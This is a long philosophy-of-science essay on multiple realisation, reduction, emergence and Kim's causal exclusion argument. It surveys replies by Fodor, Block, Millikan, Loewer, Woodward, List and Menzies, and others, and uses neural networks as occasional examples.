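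Whether a higher-level kind has a lower-level translation depends partly on what counts as a different realisation. Millikan distinguishes mechanisms that work on different principles from mechanisms that apply the same principle in different materials, and finds only the first kind of difference interesting. For example, a square steel peg and a square wooden peg fail to fit a round hole for the same reason.

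Neural networks provide an extreme example. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons can be in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders, each a different microstate, but anyone who understood one would understand the rest. Two networks that did arithmetic by different methods would be a better example for Fodor.

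### Jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that pain has many realisations but argues that this counts against a general science of pain. Kim compares pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined together, and the one about nephrite would be untested.

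Philosophers call a property projectible if what we find in some instances gives us reason to expect the same in the next. Suppose, to use Block's example, that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If that combined category were projectible, doctors would have evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus without having tested it on any.

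Suppose that pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Then a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the three states. Kim argues that if this list is too mixed to appear in a law, so is pain. Sharp pains at random intervals may cause anxiety in humans, but only because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect the same of Martians. In Kim's view, psychology splits into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, just as a theory of jade would split into theories of two minerals.

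Fodor later replied that jade is a closed list, because only those two minerals could be jade, whereas the list of possible pains is open. Block thinks this helps Kim, since an open list looks even less projectible. Fodor also held, as Loewer reports, that evidence can support a claim about pain without supporting the same claim about the list. That may be so for scientists who don't know that pain and the list are equivalent. But Sober points out that once they know, any theory of evidence based on probability treats the two claims alike.

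Block's better answer is that the laws of nature limit which structures can think or see, and evolution and learning favour the ones that work well. Creatures with different brains may therefore be alike in more than the property that defines the kind. For example, the psychologist Roger Shepard found that the probability of an animal treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar, both for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code. He also showed that, on simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a good engineer would design it to follow this curve.

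Other findings depend on how a particular body works. In the Second World War, American pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work, done without a local anaesthetic, when the air in their sinuses expanded. We have little reason to expect this in a creature with a different nervous system. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict.

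Magnets and fluids differ more than jadeite and nephrite do, yet they share a law near their critical points, which supports Block's view. Measurements on magnets alone would not have justified a prediction about fluids, so Kim is right about the evidence. But the renormalisation group gives physicists a reason to expect the same law in both. A mixed list can support a law if its members behave alike in the relevant respect, and scientists need a reason to think they do.

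### Whether one science could cover humans and robots

Millikan finds two reasons why members of a kind are alike. Samples of a chemical compound are alike because they have the same inner structure. Members of what Millikan calls a historical kind are alike because they are copies of one another or of the same model, or because the same environment shaped them. The 1969 Plymouth Valiant is an example of a historical kind. Its fenders tended to rust before the rest of the body, and a mechanic who had seen this on a few Valiants could expect it on others, because they were all built from the same plan. Humans are also a historical kind, which is why psychologists can study some people and learn about others.

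Humans, Martians and independently designed robots would have neither kind of connection. They might all meet the same functional definition of pain, but anything that followed from it would be true by definition, not an empirical discovery. Millikan therefore doubts that a single empirical science could cover them all. Natural selection doesn't change this much, because it can explain why a fish, a penguin and an otter all swim with similar motions, but not why they would be alike in other ways.

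Millikan's argument doesn't rule out a third reason for likeness, which is Block's limits on possible designs. Shepard's curve suggests that these limits produce at least a few laws across unrelated minds, though pigeons and people do share distant ancestors. The argument is also compatible with Gresham's law, if the law holds because people prefer to spend the coin they value less. The material of the money would then be irrelevant, since the users of beads and of banknotes are the same species. Millikan's argument about robots also assumes that their designers did not copy the principles from humans, so it is less clear whether it applies to language models, which learn from human writing.

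### What physics can still explain

Even if money is not a physical kind, physics might explain Gresham's law. Suppose that every physical form of S1 leads by law to some physical form of S2. Then S1 → S2 follows from those laws and the two lists of physical forms. Fodor objects that the lists are not laws, so the derivation can't show that S1 → S2 is a law. Sober finds this hard to accept, because the premises are necessary given the laws of nature, and so the conclusion is too. Some accepted laws also amount to lists. For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. One could answer that water boils by the same process at all those temperatures, whereas beads and cheques work in different ways. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it means that laws can't contain lists.

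The lower level can also show when a higher-level regularity will fail. Sober imagines that cigarettes contain either a stronger or a weaker carcinogen. Suppose the stronger one causes cancer in 20% of the smokers who inhale it, the weaker one in 10%, and equal numbers of smokers inhale each. The overall risk is then 15%, but it would rise if manufacturers used more of the stronger one. As in the altered three-state example, the higher-level figure holds only while the mixture stays the same.

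Loewer objects to a different part of Fodor's position, the idea that the laws of economics are extra facts that physics does not settle. Fodor suggests this when he writes that special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together". Loewer accepts the weaker reading, in which Fodor is saying only that economics has its own concepts and methods.

To test this, Loewer imagines two worlds with the same physical facts and laws, where Gresham's law is a basic law in only one of them. Because money supervenes on the physical facts, people in both worlds make the same payments and hoard the same gold. The physical facts and laws also settle what would have happened if the German government had printed less paper money, so that is the same in both worlds too. The extra law makes no difference to anything that happens, or physically could happen, in either world. It might affect whether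 Gresham's law would still hold under different laws of physics, but no experiment could test that.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has defended higher-level explanations because some regularities look like coincidences without them. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. A physical history of every conception would imply this result but make it look like a huge coincidence, whereas R. A. Fisher's theory of how natural selection affects the sex ratio explains it. Loewer agrees that Kitcher has a point, but if the regularity already follows from physics, adding a basic law of biology can't make it any less of a coincidence. Fisher's theory more plausibly identifies a pattern in what physics produces. Loewer's criticism therefore defeats the claim that economics has extra basic laws, but economics may still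 need its own concepts.

### Three ways a translation can fail

People who say that a higher-level term has no translation may mean that nobody knows one. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists learned that it is H₂O, but their ignorance was not evidence that water lacked a chemical definition.

People who say a higher-level kind has no lower-level translation may instead mean that it has no short definition at the lower level. Money probably has no short definition in the vocabulary of physics. A complete list of its physical forms may exist, but no one could write it down or use it. Sober notes that if calling such a list "open-ended" means only that we don't know all the entries, it is no objection to reduction in principle. It is hard to prove that no short definition exists, so even for money this is a well-supported guess.

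Finally, a kind may have a definition that explains nothing. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both cause sleep. Defining a sleeping drug as one with some property that causes sleep covers both, but doesn't explain how either works. A list of the lower-level states that make up a kind can be equally unhelpful. Block points out that if physicists had to do psychology to find out which physical states belong on the list for pain, deriving psychological laws from that list would explain less than one might hope.

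A neural network's capabilities can have definitions of this kind. Suppose "can translate French" means getting at least 900 of 1,000 chosen sentences right, according to a list of acceptable translations. For any file of weights, a simple program could run the network and count the correct answers. This defines the capability exactly, using only arithmetic on the weights and a fixed list. But you couldn't tell from the definition how any network translates, or how well it would do on other sentences. To explain that, a researcher would have to find out what the networks that pass have in common besides passing, if anything.

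### Conceptual emergence

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls emergence conceptual when people must introduce a different way of representing a phenomenon to understand it or represent it effectively (*Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, The Brains Blog). Anderson's example of superconductivity fits this definition because explaining it required new concepts. Conceptual emergence requires no extra laws of nature, so Loewer's objection does not apply to it.

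Humphreys tests the idea on convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by applying small filters across a picture in successive layers. Each layer depends on the one before but represents the picture in a new way, and at first nobody understood those representations well. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method for mapping a layer's activity back to pixels, which showed that the first layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. Humphreys thinks this weakens the case for emergence, because each layer's representations are built from simpler ones in the layer below. "Edge" can now be translated into pixel values, though it is still more useful than a list of them.

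Humphreys also raised the possibility that the method itself produces some of the clarity. He compared it to CT scanning, where the raw data form a picture called a sinogram that most people can't read. A mathematical transformation turns the sinogram into a recognisable image of the body. Engineers know what the scanner measured and why the transformation is correct. For neural networks, Humphreys regarded it as an open question whether the readable pictures were artefacts. Some expert radiographers can reportedly read certain sinograms directly, so whether a representation is opaque depends partly on who is looking.

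In the comments below the post, Humphreys suggests that image-labelling networks often have recognisable internal concepts partly because people train them on human-labelled pictures and want outputs that humans can use. Humphreys thinks a more interesting case would be a network trained without labels whose internal representations combined systematically and had a stable interpretation, but matched no existing human concept.

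## Downward causation and the exclusion argument

Economics may need its own concepts even if physics determines every payment anyone makes. That leaves open whether the properties those concepts describe can cause anything, and in particular whether a property of a whole can change what its parts do. Philosophers call the latter downward causation.

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "downward causation" in 1974, using the example of worker termites' jaws, which are very well suited to gnawing wood. Counterbalance's *Downward Causation* sets out the two explanations that Campbell thought a biologist needs. The first is that a termite's genes contain instructions for the proteins that make up its jaw. This doesn't explain why termites have those genes rather than some of the countless others that chemistry allows. The second explanation concerns whole animals. Termites with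 useful jaws did better, so the genes for such jaws spread. Workers rarely breed, so the benefit went mostly to relatives with the same genes. How well a jaw works therefore helps determine which molecules later termites contain.

In natural selection, some animals leave more offspring than others, and every molecule involved still follows the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry. Campbell's example therefore requires only weak emergence.

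### Causes over time and causes at an instant

Large things obviously affect small ones. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, imagines dropping a one-kilogram vase from an office window. The falling vase scatters air molecules partly because of its one-kilogram mass, which none of its parts has. The puzzling cases are those in which a whole acts on its own parts. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry thought that consciousness governs nerve impulses much as an eddy carries drops of water or a rolling wheel carries its atoms downhill.

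Downward causation is not circular if the effect comes later than the cause, which philosophers call diachronic causation. For example, a bird's flight at one moment causes its tail to be further along at the next. The bird's earlier state includes the tail's earlier position but not its later one, so nothing has to cause itself.

Downward causation is much harder to understand if it is synchronic, meaning that the cause and the effect are simultaneous. An eddy exists at noon only because each drop in it is moving in a certain way at noon. If the eddy also causes one of those drops to move that way at noon, the drop's motion helps to bring about itself.

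Kim traces the problem to the principle that an object must already have a property before it can use the powers that come with it. If the drop still has to get its motion from the eddy, it isn't yet moving as the eddy requires, so there is no eddy yet to move it. *How causal is “circular causality”?* points out that scientists generally take causes to precede their effects, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects the principle and accepts causal circles.

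Believers in downward causation don't need the synchronic kind, since an eddy at noon can still affect where the drops are a second later. Kim's better-known argument is meant to show that properties that can't be reduced to their physical basis can't have even this kind of effect.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose a pain makes someone worried a moment later. The pain supervenes on one brain state, P, and the worry on a later one, P\*. Given P\*, the worry must occur, whatever happened before. Kim infers that the pain can cause the worry only by causing P\*. People reason in the same way when they take ibuprofen to relieve pain by changing the body. If Kim is right, one mental state can cause another only through downward causation.

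The exclusion argument is that the pain can't cause P\* either. It has five premises:

1. Supervenience: there can be no difference in higher-level properties without a physical difference.
2. Distinctness: higher-level properties are not identical with physical ones.
3. Causal closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No systematic overdetermination: physical effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets strike at once.
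5. Exclusion: a sufficient physical cause leaves no work for any other cause, except in cases of overdetermination.

By closure, P\* has a sufficient physical cause, and the obvious candidate is P. By distinctness, the pain is not P. Exclusion then rules out the pain as a cause of P\* unless P\* has two separate sufficient causes, and that can't be so every time a pain has an effect. The pain therefore doesn't cause P\*. Since it could have caused the worry only by causing P\*, it doesn't cause the worry either.

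So anyone who accepts the other four premises must either identify the pain with a physical state, in which case it causes whatever that state causes, or treat it as distinct, in which case it causes nothing. The second option is epiphenomenalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* observes that if this view were true, mindless bodies would behave exactly as people do now. Kim's target is non-reductive physicalism, which holds that higher-level properties supervene on physical properties, are distinct from them, and are causes. Fodor's view of the special sciences is an example.

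### Giving up distinctness

Kim gives up distinctness wherever possible, using a method called functional reduction. Scientists first define a property by what it does, then find what does it, and then explain how. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to do this, and molecular biologists worked out how. This discovery doesn't lead people to doubt that genes have effects.

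Pain might be reduced in the same way. Someone could define it as the state that injury typically causes and that typically causes avoidance. If neuroscientists found that a certain brain state plays this role in humans, each human pain would have exactly the causal powers of that brain state. In Kim's view, there would then be little reason to treat them as two things. Unlike Nagel's method, this method needs no bridge law between pains and brain states, because the definition of pain already connects it to injury and behaviour.

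The method explains how each individual pain can have effects. But because of multiple realisation, it does not identify pain in general with any single physical state, as Kim accepts.

The way pain feels is a more awkward exception. Kim doubts that anyone can define a feeling by what it does, so by his own argument the feeling must have no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists him among those who think, "somewhat reluctantly" in his case, that such qualities are irreducible. The identity reply therefore restores most of the mind's effects, but it does not account for people crying out because of how pain feels, which is the example that makes epiphenomenalism hardest to believe.

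### Giving up closure

Supporters of closure say the history of science contains many confirming cases and no clear exceptions. Kim adds that if closure were false, even a complete physics could not account for every physical event. But closure alone doesn't rule out mental causes, because an effect with a sufficient physical cause might have another cause as well.

Strong emergentists accept that consequence, provided that "physics" means the theory of the smallest parts. In *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, Corry (2013) argues that they may not even have to reject closure. If an object made entirely of electrons, which are negatively charged, became positively charged when they were in the right arrangement, the new charge would be an emergent property with effects of its own. The charge would also be a physical property, so its effects would have a physical cause, as closure requires.

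To exclude such objects, Kim needs a stronger principle, that every physical effect has a cause traceable to the properties of the individual objects of fundamental physics. Corry objects that this simply denies what emergentists assert. It does, but it is still a well-supported empirical claim, because nobody has found either matter that behaves like the imaginary object or a special force in the brain. Kim cannot, however, treat the principle as part of the meaning of physicalism.

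In *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, Yates (2024) accepts a strong form of closure, in which basic physical properties supply all the powers needed for every physical effect. He argues that higher-level properties still play a causal role, and uses the way forces combine as his example.

Suppose two equal positive charges are each one metre from a point X, and each produces an electric field of strength 1 there. If the charges are also one metre from each other, their fields at X point in directions 60 degrees apart and combine to a strength of about 1.73. If the charges are on opposite sides of X, two metres apart, the fields cancel. The charges and their distances from X are the same in both cases.

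Yates argues that the change in distance between the charges matters only because it changes the angle. Charges two metres apart cancel at the point midway between them but reinforce each other at a point three metres from both. Yates counts the angle as a higher-level property because different sets of distances can produce the same angle. The charges supply the power to accelerate a particle at X, and the angle helps determine the effect of that power. Yates regards this as a kind of downward causation.

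Kim could give a good answer by placing the angle in the physical base, where it competes with no other cause. His description of a system's microstructure includes both its particles and the relations among them, and the angle follows from the three distances by trigonometry. Yates shows that a theory that lists only what each particle can do is incomplete. Higher-level causes therefore remain possible, but a further argument is needed to show that pain or money plays the kind of causal role that an angle does.

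### Accepting two causes

A defender of distinct mental causes could instead accept that actions have two sufficient causes. The philosopher Eugene Mills argued in 1996 that this is the dualist's best option. On his account, a movement has both a mental and a physical cause if either would have produced it without the other. Stephen Schiffer, another philosopher, found such redundancy hard to believe.

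Mills's condition is hard to combine with supervenience. If pains supervene on brain states, a pain could occur without its actual brain state only if some other physical state replaced that state. The movement would then still have a physical cause, so we would learn nothing about what the pain could do alone.

But supervenience also makes the second cause less suspicious. When two bullets strike at once, we explain it by conspiracy or coincidence. A brain state guarantees the pain that accompanies it, so the pair needs neither explanation, and this kind of overdetermination might be harmless.

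Kim's remaining objection, in his 2006 paper *Emergence*, is that the higher-level cause would add nothing to what the physical cause already contributes. This is a serious problem for strong emergentists, who think wholes have new powers, but it matters much less for weakly emergent properties, which aren't supposed to add any.

### Whether other sciences would lose their causes

The exclusion argument uses no premise that applies only to minds. When a program crashes because it divided by zero, the voltages on the chip were already sufficient for everything the chip did next. If sufficient physical causes leave nothing for pain to cause, they seem to leave nothing for the zero to cause either. Similar reasoning applies to the acidity of vinegar and the beating of a heart. According to *Mental causation in a physical world* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Bontly concluded that, on Kim's position,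 only the properties of fundamental particles cause anything. Many philosophers think that an argument with this result must have a false premise, even if they disagree about which one.

Kim replies that wholes do have powers that their parts lack, as the falling vase does. In his view, the argument sets a property of an object against that property's physical base in the same object, rather than large objects against small ones. A heart's microstructure belongs to the whole heart, and no single cell could pump blood. If biologists can define beating by what it does and find the structure that does it, the beating has the powers of that structure. The causes that chemistry and biology describe keep their powers in the same way that genes did.

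This reply works for individual causes but is less satisfying for kinds. When the same program crashes on two makes of processor, Kim can say that on each chip the zero was a certain pattern of voltages, which caused the crash. But the programmer wants to cite what the two crashes have in common, which is not a pattern of voltages. Economists who cite Gresham's law are in the same position.

Block also worried that causal powers might drain away. Suppose every particle consists of smaller particles, without end. The exclusion argument would then seem to move causal power from each level to the one below, so that no level would keep any. Since some things do cause others, the argument could be sound only if there is a bottom level, and nobody knows whether there is one. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* describes a related difficulty for critics who say that higher levels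 are "just" patterns in the level below and so can't be causes. The level below may also be a pattern, and so may every level beneath it.

Kim replied in 2003 that causal powers do not drain to a lower level if the properties at the two levels are identical. Having a certain molecular structure may be the same property as having a certain structure of atoms, which in turn may be the same as having a certain structure of still smaller particles. These would be increasingly detailed descriptions of one property, so there would be no second property for its powers to drain into. Only properties distinct from their bases would lose their powers.

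The reply is consistent, and it means that Kim doesn't need a bottom level, but it does require an identity at every step down, however many there are. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) offers a different solution. It treats closure as a property that a set of levels can have together, with closure at a single lowest level as a special case. On that view, the sufficient cause that closure guarantees need not be at the lowest level.

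### Production and dependence

The exclusion premise seems obvious if a cause is something that produces its effect. Kim says he has this notion of causation in mind, and he takes it from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. According to Corry, neither explains it in much detail. One way to make it more definite is to say that causes transfer energy, as one pool ball does when it hits another. If nerve and muscle cells supply all the energy that raises an arm, there is none left for an intention to supply.

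Dependence is a different relation. In the simplest version, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it or if there had been no oxygen, and its dependence on the striking doesn't rule out its dependence on the oxygen. Effects usually depend on many things at once, so if causation is dependence, the exclusion premise is false. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) concludes that a close relative of Kim's argument "fails utterly" on two accounts of this general type, one used by Shapiro and Sober and the other by List and Menzies.

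Corry shows that exclusion also fails if a cause is whatever guarantees its effect under the laws of nature. A beam of particles with a spin of ½ splits in two when it passes through an uneven magnetic field. Electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons, all have this spin, and they are the only particles with a rest mass of 0.511 million electronvolts. Either property therefore guarantees that the beam will split, yet nobody would call this a remarkable case of overdetermination. The natural judgment that the spin splits the beam and the mass merely accompanies it is about what produces the effect, not what guarantees it.

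This is a problem for the way Kim often presents his argument. He reasons that P guarantees the pain and that the pain, if it is a cause, guarantees P\*. He concludes that P guarantees P\* and so qualifies as its cause. But a guarantee is too weak to exclude other causes, as the beam example shows. Production may be strong enough to exclude them, but the chain of guarantees doesn't establish that P produces P\*. Corry concludes that no single notion of causation can both make P a cause of P\* by this reasoning and exclude other causes.

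The version that relies on closure avoids this gap, because closure supplies the physical cause directly. But it requires every physical effect to have a physical cause that *produces* it. The success of physics is good evidence that earlier physical states are sufficient for later ones, or at least for their probabilities, but weaker evidence that they produce them. Some philosophers, including James Woodward, hold that causation exists only at larger scales. If they are right, nothing at the fundamental level produces anything, so nothing there can exclude a higher-level cause.

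Kim replies that dependence is not enough, because when people say that their intentions move their bodies, they mean that the intentions bring the movements about. That standard may be right for intentions, but it would be strange for a programmer to apply it to a crash. The zero in the divisor added no energy to what was already in the circuits, yet the program would have kept running if the user had entered a trip of one hour.

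## Causes as things that make a difference

Replacing the zero with a one is an intervention, in which someone changes one variable from outside and sees what else changes. Interventionists define causation in these terms. Woodward (2018) gives a minimal version in *Explanatory Autonomy*: X causes Y, in certain background conditions, if some intervention that changed X from one value to another would also change Y.

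As in an ideal experiment, an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. Smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, so people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often. But scrubbing a smoker's fingers clean would not change the risk of cancer, so yellow fingers don't cause it. The intervention doesn't have to be possible in practice. The Moon causes tides because the tides would differ if something moved the Moon.

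A variable can be anything with at least two possible values, such as a temperature, an interest rate, whether somebody is angry or an activation in a neural network. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, criticises interventionism but grants that it easily allows for causes in biology, psychology and the social sciences. Interventionism also counts the physical realisers of these causes as causes, since changing the voltages on a chip can prevent a crash too. The dispute is over how the higher-level causes and their realisers are related.

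### A pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a crimson target, and it pecks. One could say that it pecked because the target was red or because it was crimson. Both claims meet the minimal definition, since changing the target to blue would remove both properties and stop the pecking. But the second claim implies that the exact shade mattered, even though the pigeon would have pecked just as readily at scarlet.

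Yablo concluded that causes should be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. "Crimson" has too much detail, and "coloured" has too little because the pigeon ignores blue.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn this idea into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditionals are true:

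1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

A conditional is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest situations where its "if" part is true, meaning those most like the actual one. Red passes both tests. Crimson passes the first but fails the second, provided that the closest situations without a crimson target include some with a target of another shade of red.

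The definition also works for quantities. Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because 200 mg would also have worked.

The second conditional separates making a difference from merely being sufficient. If a man takes contraceptive pills, he won't become pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

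### When a cause excludes its own realiser

According to Kim's exclusion premise, an effect that has a sufficient physical cause cannot also have a higher-level one. List and Menzies test this premise on an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many neural patterns can realise the same intention.

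Suppose that a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit (M), that a particular neural pattern realises this intention (N), and that the monkey reaches (B). If M makes a difference to B, we can work out whether N does too.

N passes the first test. M is present whenever N is, and N actually occurred, so the closest situations with N are among the closest situations with M. The monkey reaches in all the closest situations with M, and therefore in the closest situations with N.

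For the second test, we remove N. In some of the closest situations without N, the monkey may not intend to reach for the fruit, and so doesn't reach. In others, it may still have the intention, realised by a different pattern. N therefore makes a difference only if the monkey would fail to reach in all of those situations where the intention remains.

Presumably it would still reach if a few neurons had fired a little earlier or later. If so, the intention makes a difference to the reaching and the neural pattern does not, even though the pattern was sufficient for it. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It happens when the higher-level property makes a difference to the effect, and the effect would still occur under at least some of the smallest changes to the property's lower-level realiser.

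If every one of those changes would prevent the effect, both properties make a difference. In an example from Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, a person's intention to dial a phone number causes them to dial and also makes their hand shake. Suppose that with a slightly different neural pattern the person would still have dialled, but with a steady hand. The intention then makes a difference to both effects, while the neural pattern makes a difference only to the shaking.

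Upwards exclusion, the kind Kim has in mind, is also possible. A lower-level property can make a difference when the higher-level one doesn't, either because some other close realisers of the higher-level property would not produce the effect or because the effect would occur in some of the closest situations without that property. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson, rather than its being red, would make the difference.

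Kim regards the exclusion principle as virtually true by definition. If causes are difference-makers, the principle is contingent: it holds for some systems and fails for others. List and Menzies also have to give up part of what many people mean by causal closure. They can agree that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, but not that every such effect has a physical difference-maker.

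### Which situations are close

These results depend on which situations count as close. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections on this point.

In Jäger's version of the pigeon story, scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Crimson now passes both tests, so it makes a difference, as red does. But the pigeon is no more sensitive to shades than it was before, and the blue disk's presence in the box seems irrelevant to which property of the crimson disk made the pigeon peck.

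Jäger's second objection concerns the first conditional, "if F were present, G would be present." In David Lewis's standard theory, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself. The conditional is therefore automatically true whenever F and G both occurred, so it can't rule anything out. List and Menzies avoid this by counting some other situations as equally close, but Jäger argues that nothing determines how many.

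Whether something makes a difference depends heavily on how many situations count as closest to the actual one. Suppose someone waves for a taxi. If only very similar situations count, both the intention to wave for a taxi and the vaguer intention to wave make a difference. If situations in which the person waves at a friend instead also count, the vaguer intention no longer makes a difference. If situations in which a distraction stops the person from waving count too, neither intention makes a difference.

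Lewis's view seems to match ordinary speech. If Anna bets Beth that the light would come on if she flicked the switch, and then flicks it and the light comes on, Beth has to pay, even if the bulb was loose and might easily have failed.

List and Menzies say that the choice of what to hold fixed depends on context and on the standards of each science. Economists, for example, sometimes require a causal relation to hold whatever people in the market happen to know. Special sciences, they suggest, generally expect their causal relations to hold when the physical realiser changes. That is a reasonable description of scientific practice, but it makes downwards exclusion partly a consequence of what scientists choose to hold fixed.

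In a repair that builds on Yablo, Jäger asks what would have happened if the disk had been red but not crimson. The pigeon would still have pecked, so crimson was not required, even though the box held no other red disk. On this account, a cause must be required for its effect, and nothing more specific may be required. A property and its realiser can therefore never both cause the same effect, because if the realiser were required, the higher-level property would not be enough. So the exclusion principle always holds for difference-makers, but it often rules out the realiser rather than the higher-level property.

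The repair needs a further restriction. Suppose the pigeon also pecks at anything with a worm on it. If the target had been "red or wormy" but not red, it would have had a worm on it, and the pigeon would have pecked. So red would not be required either. Jäger rules out such artificial combinations, and suggests identifying them as properties much less natural than the ones they combine.

### Whether crimson is a cause too

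Weslake thinks that List and Menzies mistake proportionality, a virtue of explanations, for a condition on causes. Proportionality requires, roughly, that *every* relevant change to the cause would change the effect, while the interventionist definition of a cause requires only that *some* change would.

A plant shows why the stronger requirement is a problem. It survives on a moderate amount of water but dies if it gets none or too much. A gardener gives it none, and it dies. The lack of water clearly caused its death, although flooding it would have killed it too. If every change to a cause had to matter, the cause would have to be "no water or too much water", which is a much stranger candidate.

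By the same reasoning, the target's being crimson did cause the pecking, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. "Red" is still the better answer, because it tells us more about when the pigeon will peck. In Weslake's view, people hesitate to say "because it was crimson" because the statement, though true, would mislead listeners into thinking that other shades of red would not have worked.

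If Weslake is right, the intention and the neural pattern both cause the monkey to reach. Every event that has a cause can then have a physical cause, as defenders of closure want, and the exclusion principle is false. This view handles the plant better and fits the usual interventionist definitions. It rejects List and Menzies's most striking conclusion, that the realiser is often not a cause, but it doesn't help Kim, because the intention is still a cause.

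The higher level also keeps some independence. Jäger remarks that if only psychology can supply the proportional cause of an action, psychology has a privileged role in explanation, whether or not "cause" and "difference-maker" mean the same thing.

### When lower-level detail stops mattering

Woodward describes this independence without denying that realisers are causes. Suppose a very large set of lower-level variables and a much smaller set of higher-level variables both affect some outcome. The lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once an intervention has fixed the values of the higher-level variables, any further change to the lower-level ones that preserves those values makes no difference to the outcome.

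Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* uses a gas as its standard example. Describing each molecule takes six numbers, three for position and three for momentum. These numbers affect the pressure on the container, but changing them without changing the gas's temperature or volume has, with negligible exceptions, no effect on the pressure.

Woodward requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect, or nearly the same, however it is realised. A good coarse-graining must meet a similar condition. In the altered three-state example, a and b leave their group G at different rates, so the instruction "put the system in G" is ambiguous, because its effect depends on whether the system is put in a or b.

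Conditional irrelevance is relative to an outcome. Temperature and pressure are enough to explain much of what a gas does, but explaining its specific heat (the energy needed to warm it by one degree) requires quantum mechanics. Irrelevance can also be approximate, or hold only over long enough times, as when fast molecular fluctuations settle down before anyone measures the result.

Woodward concludes that when lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant, scientists lose nothing by using the higher-level variables. They often have no choice, because nobody could measure or calculate with 10²⁴ quantities. It does not follow that a lower-level explanation would be worse if someone could produce one. Woodward's conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that higher-level explanations are superior in principle, and it is sufficient for an engineer or a psychologist.

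### A neuron's membrane and its channels

Woodward uses conditional irrelevance to defend downward causation, with the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as the main example. A neuron's membrane contains channels that let sodium and potassium ions through. The voltage across the membrane affects how easily the ions pass, and the ions that pass through then change the voltage. This cycle produces the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals.

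The channels are parts of the membrane, so the voltage, a property of the whole membrane, seems to act on the membrane's parts. Some philosophers object that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. Woodward agrees that a body of water does not push its own molecules around. But in the interventionist theory only variables are causes, not things like membranes and channels. The voltage is not made of the channels' conductances, which measure how easily ions get through.

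Woodward counts variables as distinct if any value of one is possible together with any value of the others. Causal laws may rule out some combinations, but logic, mathematics and the meanings of the terms must not. The voltage and the conductances pass this test, but "saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail it because nobody can do the second without the first.

Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments also showed that experimenters could control the voltage separately in practice. They used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level, however the ions moved. This stopped the channels from influencing the voltage but still let the voltage influence the channels. The conductances changed as the model predicts. Experimenters can also alter the channels by molecular means while the clamp holds the voltage steady.

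The channels take a short time to respond, so the cycle does not involve the simultaneous causation that Kim found incoherent. The model leaves out this delay, which probably makes no difference to the general shape of the pulse. It also leaves out the electric fields of individual atoms in the membrane. Woodward treats it as an empirical claim that, once the voltage is fixed, these fields make no difference to the shape of the pulse or the opening of the channels. The claim does not extend to everything a neuron does. To explain the behaviour of dendrites, the branches that receive signals, researchers use models that divide the cell into as many as a thousand compartments.

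A harder problem is that nobody can change the voltage without moving the electric charges, because the voltage supervenes on the charges. An intervention on the voltage is supposed to affect the channels only through the voltage. If the charges are a rival cause, every attempt to change the voltage also changes that rival cause, so no such experiment is a proper intervention. The exclusion argument would then apply again, as a problem about experimental controls.

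Interventionists can answer that experimenters need to control only for things that could have varied separately. A doctor who tests a drug controls for age because patients of different ages can take the same dose. Nobody could change the voltage while holding every charge in place, just as nobody could change the average height of a class while every pupil stayed the same height.

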